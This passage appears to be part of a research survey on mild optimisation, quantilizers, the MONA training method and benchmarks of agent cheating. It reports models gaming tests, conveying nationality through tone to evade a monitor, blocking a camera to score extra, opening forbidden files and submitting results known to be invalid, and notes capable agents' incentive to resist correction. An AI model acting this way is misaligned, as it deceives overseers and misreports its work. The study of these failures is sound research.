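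If the risk of catastrophe in the trusted distribution is c, the risk in one round is at most c/q. With c at one in a million and q at 0.1, that is one in 100,000. If every round multiplies the limit by another 10, it reaches 1 after six rounds and no longer limits the risk. Demski hoped that each round might get better at spotting catastrophes, so that the added risks would shrink fast enough to keep their total small, but he could not show that they would. A bad scoring rule chosen by chance in one round also affects later rounds, and nothing in the design reliably corrects it.

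He also had a more basic doubt. A round must select fairly narrowly to find a system that understands what people want, while many other systems may have goals that are just as coherent but very different. If those systems make up more of the trusted distribution than the fraction q that the round keeps, c is larger than q and the limit c/q exceeds 1. A comment under the essay suggests sampling only small changes to a system that people already trust, and stopping unless each round clearly lowers the risk. That would help if small changes were reliably harmless, but changing a single answer can alter how the next round selects.

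### The 2016 conditional

Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources and improve its own abilities, because both help it to succeed. Taylor and colleagues thought mild optimisation would be much simpler to achieve if researchers could first build systems that did not try to modify themselves or "outsource computation to the physical world". Designers might then tune a system's capability until its results were good enough, without worrying that it would acquire more resources and start maximising.

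A maximiser that can think only of plans A, B and E picks B, so a cap on its capability works. If it can think only of A, B and F, it picks F, and the cap on the first system does not limit the second. Replacing the cap with a mild goal does not rule out F either, because F also passes a satisficer's threshold. A cap limits what a system can do and a mild goal limits how hard it tries, but neither is secure until something keeps the system from borrowing or building more optimisation elsewhere. Solving that problem would remove part of the need for a mild goal, at least for jobs that a capped system can do.

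In 2016, Taylor and colleagues knew of no method that met all their conditions. They discussed systems that are uncertain about their goals and therefore treat their operators with care. This uncertainty can counteract the incentive to gather resources, but the incentive returns at once if the system becomes confident of the wrong goal. They hoped that work on the narrower problem of letting people switch a system's objective, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the switch, might lead to a system with no incentive to change its computing resources.

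Developers can also deny a system permission to start other programs or edit its own code. This doesn't require a theory of incentives, but the restriction must hold against a system that has a reason to bypass it. It also prevents useful delegation as well as dangerous delegation.

### Do trained systems choose their own design?

All these arguments describe an agent that compares ways of deciding and picks the one that serves its score. A trained system may instead have learned to finish a task and stop, without ever considering whether a different kind of agent would finish it better. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) accept that problems of reflective stability are "not obviously present" in the language models of the time. They also note that researchers disagree about whether such problems need to be solved before intellectual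 work can be safely handed to AI systems.

They also propose a way the problems could appear later. A model working on long tasks has to step back at times and reconsider its priorities, or it will stay stuck on an approach that isn't working. If its preferences are also unstable, stepping back could lead it to drop the restraints it started with. Lucassen and colleagues built preliminary tests for both tendencies and ran them on models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Both tendencies were stronger in larger and more capable models. This is early evidence from models that are now old, and it doesn't show a model abandoning its restraints.

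The objection is convincing against the idea that a satisficer might study its own code and decide to become a maximiser, but it is weaker against concerns about delegation. A coding agent might start ten helpers because training rewarded finished work, without judging how agents should decide. If one of those helpers pursues its instructions without limit, the restraint on the first agent has still failed.

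## Whether mildness differs from weakness

A system that stays mild, and starts only mild helpers, is still a poor choice if it does much worse work than an unrestrained one. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) discuss satisficers and quantilizers as ways to limit how much a system optimises while it is running. The main attraction of such limits is that they could prevent reward hacking even when nobody can detect it. But the researchers expect a significant loss of performance, because the limits restrict planning and execution "uniformly", and they doubt that the approach is cost-effective.

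The size of the loss depends on the job. A 0.1-quantilizer loses very little on an ordinary paperclip order, but it would hardly ever choose a repair that only one worker in a million would try. A very capable system would be most valuable on jobs that need such a repair.

The designer could lower a quantilizer's q only for jobs that need stronger optimisation. The restriction would then no longer be uniform, but the system would regain strength on those jobs by losing protection on them. A quantilizer is also roughly equivalent to a maximiser with a few bits of output, which adds to the suspicion that it is just a weaker maximiser.

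DeepMind's argument is an expectation without measurements to support it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested most ways of limiting optimisation in frontier systems, and call for more experiments. Developers have also accepted one such limit, the KL penalty, for years because it often improved results.

### The case for a cap

Maier and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation, whatever the drawbacks. They begin with the gap between a training objective and the model that training produces. A model can fall short of the best possible score because it cannot represent the best solution, because its training data are finite, or because training ends before it finds the best settings. In practice all three errors occur, so a trained model never quite does what its objective rewards. This gap adds to the flaws in the objective as a proxy, and developers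 cannot tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm.

The harm might also be permanent. An agent usually scores higher if it keeps working, so a capable one has a reason to resist correction. If a cap turns out to be too strict, developers can relax it and recover the lost performance, but a system past the breaking point might not let anyone correct it.

Shah and colleagues also favour precautions before there is clear evidence of harm, but they expect more warning. They assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly when developers increase computation and research effort gradually, so developers can test their methods and catch failures at each stage. This is reasonable if reward hacking grows steadily with optimisation, but much less reassuring in cases of extremal Goodhart, where a proxy works well until the search reaches an unfamiliar kind of plan.

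Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early, to leave a safety margin, or restricting what the model can represent. But a margin has to be measured from a known point, and by their own account nobody can locate that point, so their argument supports a cap without giving its size. Both methods can also make the model worse at legitimate work. A smaller network that cannot represent altering the counter may also fail to detect the bent guide that causes most of the defects. Their cap therefore gives up some capability for safety, which mild optimisation was meant to avoid.

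### Separating effort from ability

Defenders of mildness reply that a system can put less effort into a task without losing general ability. A strong chess player can play a quick, sound game against a beginner without forgetting how to play better. Some reasoning models have learned to write less while keeping nearly all their accuracy in mathematics, which offers some support for this view, though the tests gave them no opportunity to cheat.

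A direct test would compare a system with and without the restraint. If the restraint produces mildness, the restrained system should

1. succeed as often on ordinary tasks, by honest means;
2. exploit its proxy less often;
3. show its full ability when a harder task calls for it.

The next table gives invented results for four systems, per 100 jobs.

| System | Honest successes on ordinary jobs | Exploits on all jobs | Honest successes on hard jobs |
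|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained | 90 | 30 | 40 |
| Mild | 90 | 5 | 40 |
| Weaker | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Always makes little effort | 90 | 5 | 5 |

A system may use few exploits because it is unable to find them, so a low number is not by itself evidence of mildness. The maximiser that knows only plans A, B and E would start altering the counter as soon as someone gave it a manual explaining how. A mild system that reads the same manual should mostly go on making paperclips.

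A system that always makes little effort would pass any test made up of ordinary jobs. A fixed limit on thinking time could make a system behave this way. To avoid this, developers need a way to decide when a job deserves more effort, and that decision is open to abuse. If the system decides alone, it can treat counting a batch for the thousandth time as a hard job.

### Restricting the kind of optimisation

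Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning, while leaving it free to work as hard as it can on each step. Their main example comes from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which several of them co-wrote. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", combines short-sighted training with long-sighted approval.

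MONA is aimed at multi-step reward hacks, in which an early action sets up a later one and neither would earn the extra reward alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages them because it trains an agent to choose each action so as to maximise

reward now + γ × (next reward) + γ² × (the reward after that) + …,

where γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. An early action therefore gets credit for everything it makes possible. MONA leaves out the later rewards, and the agent learns to maximise

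immediate reward + approval.

Approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer has to give it without seeing what the action led to.

Suppose a paperclip system first chooses how to inspect the next batch and then makes the batch. The overseer gives 0.6 for a thorough inspection and 0.5 for a careless one. The batch will later earn 0.7 if the inspection is thorough and 0.99 if it is careless. With γ at 1, ordinary training adds the two rewards and favours the careless inspection, by 1.49 to 1.30. MONA favours the thorough one, by 0.6 to 0.5, and then trains the system to make the batch as well as it can. The overseer only needs to think that a careless inspection looks less useful, not to realise that it would make cheating easier.

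Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current situation and rewards, but not later ones. It may still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote the program. A second language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program depended on how many of those tests it passed. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told Gemini that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution.

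With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as sets in which every test had the same answer. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on a better set the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on the held-back tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically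 for an English one. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it encouraged the model to mention nationality. The model with ordinary training still hid the information in its tone, probably because it tended not to mention nationality even before this training. The accident makes it doubtful that the monitor caused the model to hide the information, but it doesn't weaken the comparison with MONA, since both methods used the same rewards.

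The third environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 at every step. The episode was supposed to end when the camera detected the first box in the hole, but an agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this, but MONA agents did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed to plan further ahead to complete the task, but some planning horizons were still long enough for that and too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

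Approval has to be based on the outcomes the overseer expects rather than on actual outcomes. In the loan task, when the researchers based approval on a frozen copy of the model's decisions, the agent learned to influence that copy through its tone, and the reward hack returned.

MONA's main drawback is that an agent will not learn a good plan if the overseer cannot see its value. The standard example is Move 37 in a 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Expert observers first took the move for a blunder and later considered it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would struggle to find such a move. This drawback is less uniform than a quantilizer's, because it affects plans that people cannot follow but not difficult plans that the overseer understands. MONA improved the real results in the programming task, but an agent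 trained with it would still not show its full ability on a job that only an incomprehensible plan can do.

MONA also gives no protection against hacks that take a single step. A program can recognise the inputs used in the tests and return stored answers, and a paperclip system can alter its counter in six minutes. Developers have to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge, which gets harder as systems can do more in one step. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems because they consider the risks too limited to justify the loss of performance. The two language-model experiments had only two steps each, so it is unclear how well MONA would work in a job with hundreds.

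### Games with glitches

In 2016, Taylor and colleagues suggested a way to compare methods for mild optimisation. Researchers would build games similar to the classic Atari ones, with glitches that a player could exploit only through a particularly clever sequence of actions. They would then look for systems that score highly without using the glitches, and prefer methods likely to work outside the games too. Researchers could use such a game to measure both how well a system plays without the glitches and whether it exploits them, and could use harder levels to test whether it still has its full ability.

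Some later environments resemble this proposal. Everitt and colleagues compared a quantilising agent with ordinary learners in a grid with a false reward tile, and the camera puzzle allows a similar comparison for MONA. The exploits in these environments are simple, though, so the results do not show what happens when only a very capable system can find the glitch.

Most of the newer tests use language models and include an exploit that the model can reach fairly easily. They mainly measure whether a model will cheat when it can. They also compare trained models, instructions and software tools, and provide little evidence about decision rules such as quantilizing or satisficing.

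The wording of a test's instructions can change how often agents cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) adapted a chess test whose original instructions told agents to beat the best available chess algorithms. An agent could reasonably have thought that outside help was allowed. When the new instructions asked for a demonstration of chess ability against other players instead, cheating fell sharply.

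### When models can cheat

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this ambiguity in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They took programming tasks from two established benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, which has short, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which has repairs to real software spread over many files. They altered the tests to contradict the written instructions and told models to follow the instructions if the two conflicted. A program can pass only by breaking the instructions, so a model's pass rate is its cheating rate. When only one expected answer in a task's tests was wrong, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 2.9 per cent of the LiveCodeBench tasks and 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks.

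More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the most capable model tested, cheated on 54 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks in which two tests contradicted each other. But the newer, more capable Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Zhong and colleagues also tried several ways of reducing cheating. The table shows their effects on tasks with contradictory tests and on the original tasks, where honest success is possible.

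| Change | Cheating | Success on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5: 92% → 1%; o3: over 85% → 33% | No significant difference |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | GPT-5: 66% → 54%; Claude Opus 4.1: 55% → 50% | Not compared |
| Option to stop and call a person, SWE-bench | GPT-5: 54% → 9%; o3: 49% → 12%; much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 | Fairly small loss |
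| Hiding the tests, SWE-bench | Almost none succeeds | Lower |
| One attempt instead of several, SWE-bench | Average: 38% → 33% | Average: 83% → 80% |

In the first and best result, GPT-5 almost stopped cheating without a measurable loss of performance. The strictest instructions told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to tailor its code to pass. These instructions made the goal clearer without limiting how hard the model could work on it.

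Allowing only one attempt does limit the work, but the trade-off was much worse. Cheating fell by five percentage points and honest success by three. DeepMind's researchers predicted this kind of loss, although the result comes from one crude limit and is averaged over several models. The option to call a person is closer to mild optimisation, because it gives a model an acceptable way to stop when honest work is failing.

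Zhong and colleagues kept reasoning effort fixed, at a medium setting or a budget of 4,096 tokens, so their experiments do not show whether a model cheats less when it thinks less. An experiment that varied reasoning effort, and counted honest successes and exploits separately, would give direct evidence on the dispute.

Instructions have worked less well in later tests. *BAITBENCH* (2026) offers agents optional shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks. Seven frontier agents reward-hacked in 57.1 per cent of runs, and prompts about the validity of the work reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid.

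CheatBench covers a wider range of work. Each task makes clear that the agent should do its own work, but includes a clue to material it should not use. Finding the clue doesn't count as cheating, but trying to use the material does. The table gives cheating rates, in per cent, for four of the nine agents. The overall figure is an average of ten categories.

| Agent | Mathematical research | Menial computation | Software engineering | Overall |
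|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 100 | 0 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 75 | 100 | 53 | 70 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 100 | 15 | 78 |

The menial tasks include finding the factors of a large number without using code. Cheating on such a task saves a lot of tedious work. A penalty on effort would make cheating more attractive, just as a penalty on hours makes altering the paperclip counter more attractive.

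Telling agents to do their own work, or not to cheat, often reduced cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to do its own work. Agents that suspected their honesty was being tested did not cheat less. In one case, after seven of its protein designs were rejected, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's work, then opened the colleague's file in its next action.

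Phan and colleagues also compared current agents with two earlier models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on matched tasks. The earlier models found fewer of the clues, which looks like weakness. They also cheated less often after finding a clue. Failure to find clues cannot explain that difference, but the earlier models may have been worse at recognising how a clue could be used. Even so, GPT-5 cheated on every task that involved factoring a number and on 95 per cent of those that involved locating a photograph.

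*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) shows the order of events more clearly. Gui gave nine coding models 20 difficult software problems, three times each, in an environment that contained no existing answers. The models usually began honestly and started looking for an existing answer when they got stuck. Almost all of them did this on some problems, mostly the hardest. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8. It was flagged on only one problem, and Gui considers its behaviour there ordinary engineering.

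Gui believes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers, and that it is not a sign of intelligence. The experiment didn't examine how the models were trained, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, developers could remove much of the cheating by fixing those environments, without limiting how hard the models work. The two Claude models rarely cheated, which shows that a strong model can be restrained, at least in the situations tested. Neither study compares these models with versions that lack this restraint, so neither shows whether it made them less capable.

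Gui's results also point to a difficulty for mild optimisation. A system should use its full ability on hard problems, but these are also the problems where models most often look for ways to avoid the work. A system that keeps trying after several failures has more chances to find a solution, whether honest or dishonest.

### When cheating counts as ability

Cheating also distorts measurements of whether a restraint makes a system weaker. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust.

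Suppose that developers trained the same model never to cheat and left its other abilities unchanged. If they had been counting cheating as success, its measured horizon could fall by more than 95 per cent, and they might conclude that the training had made it far less capable. Counting cheating as failure avoids that mistake, but the lower figure may understate the model's ability because it gives no credit for problems the model cheated on but could have solved honestly.

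Programming scores have the same problem. Gui cites an analysis by the coding-tool company Cursor, which found that one frontier model achieved most of its successes by retrieving an existing fix instead of working one out. The model's score dropped substantially when it lost access to such fixes.

Reward gaming can have consequences beyond a misleading score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation went far beyond their assigned task, and Phan and colleagues report that reward gaming contributed to this behaviour. To find out how much a restraint reduces capability, researchers would have to compare honest successes with and without the restraint, on problems where they can check how the system reached each answer.
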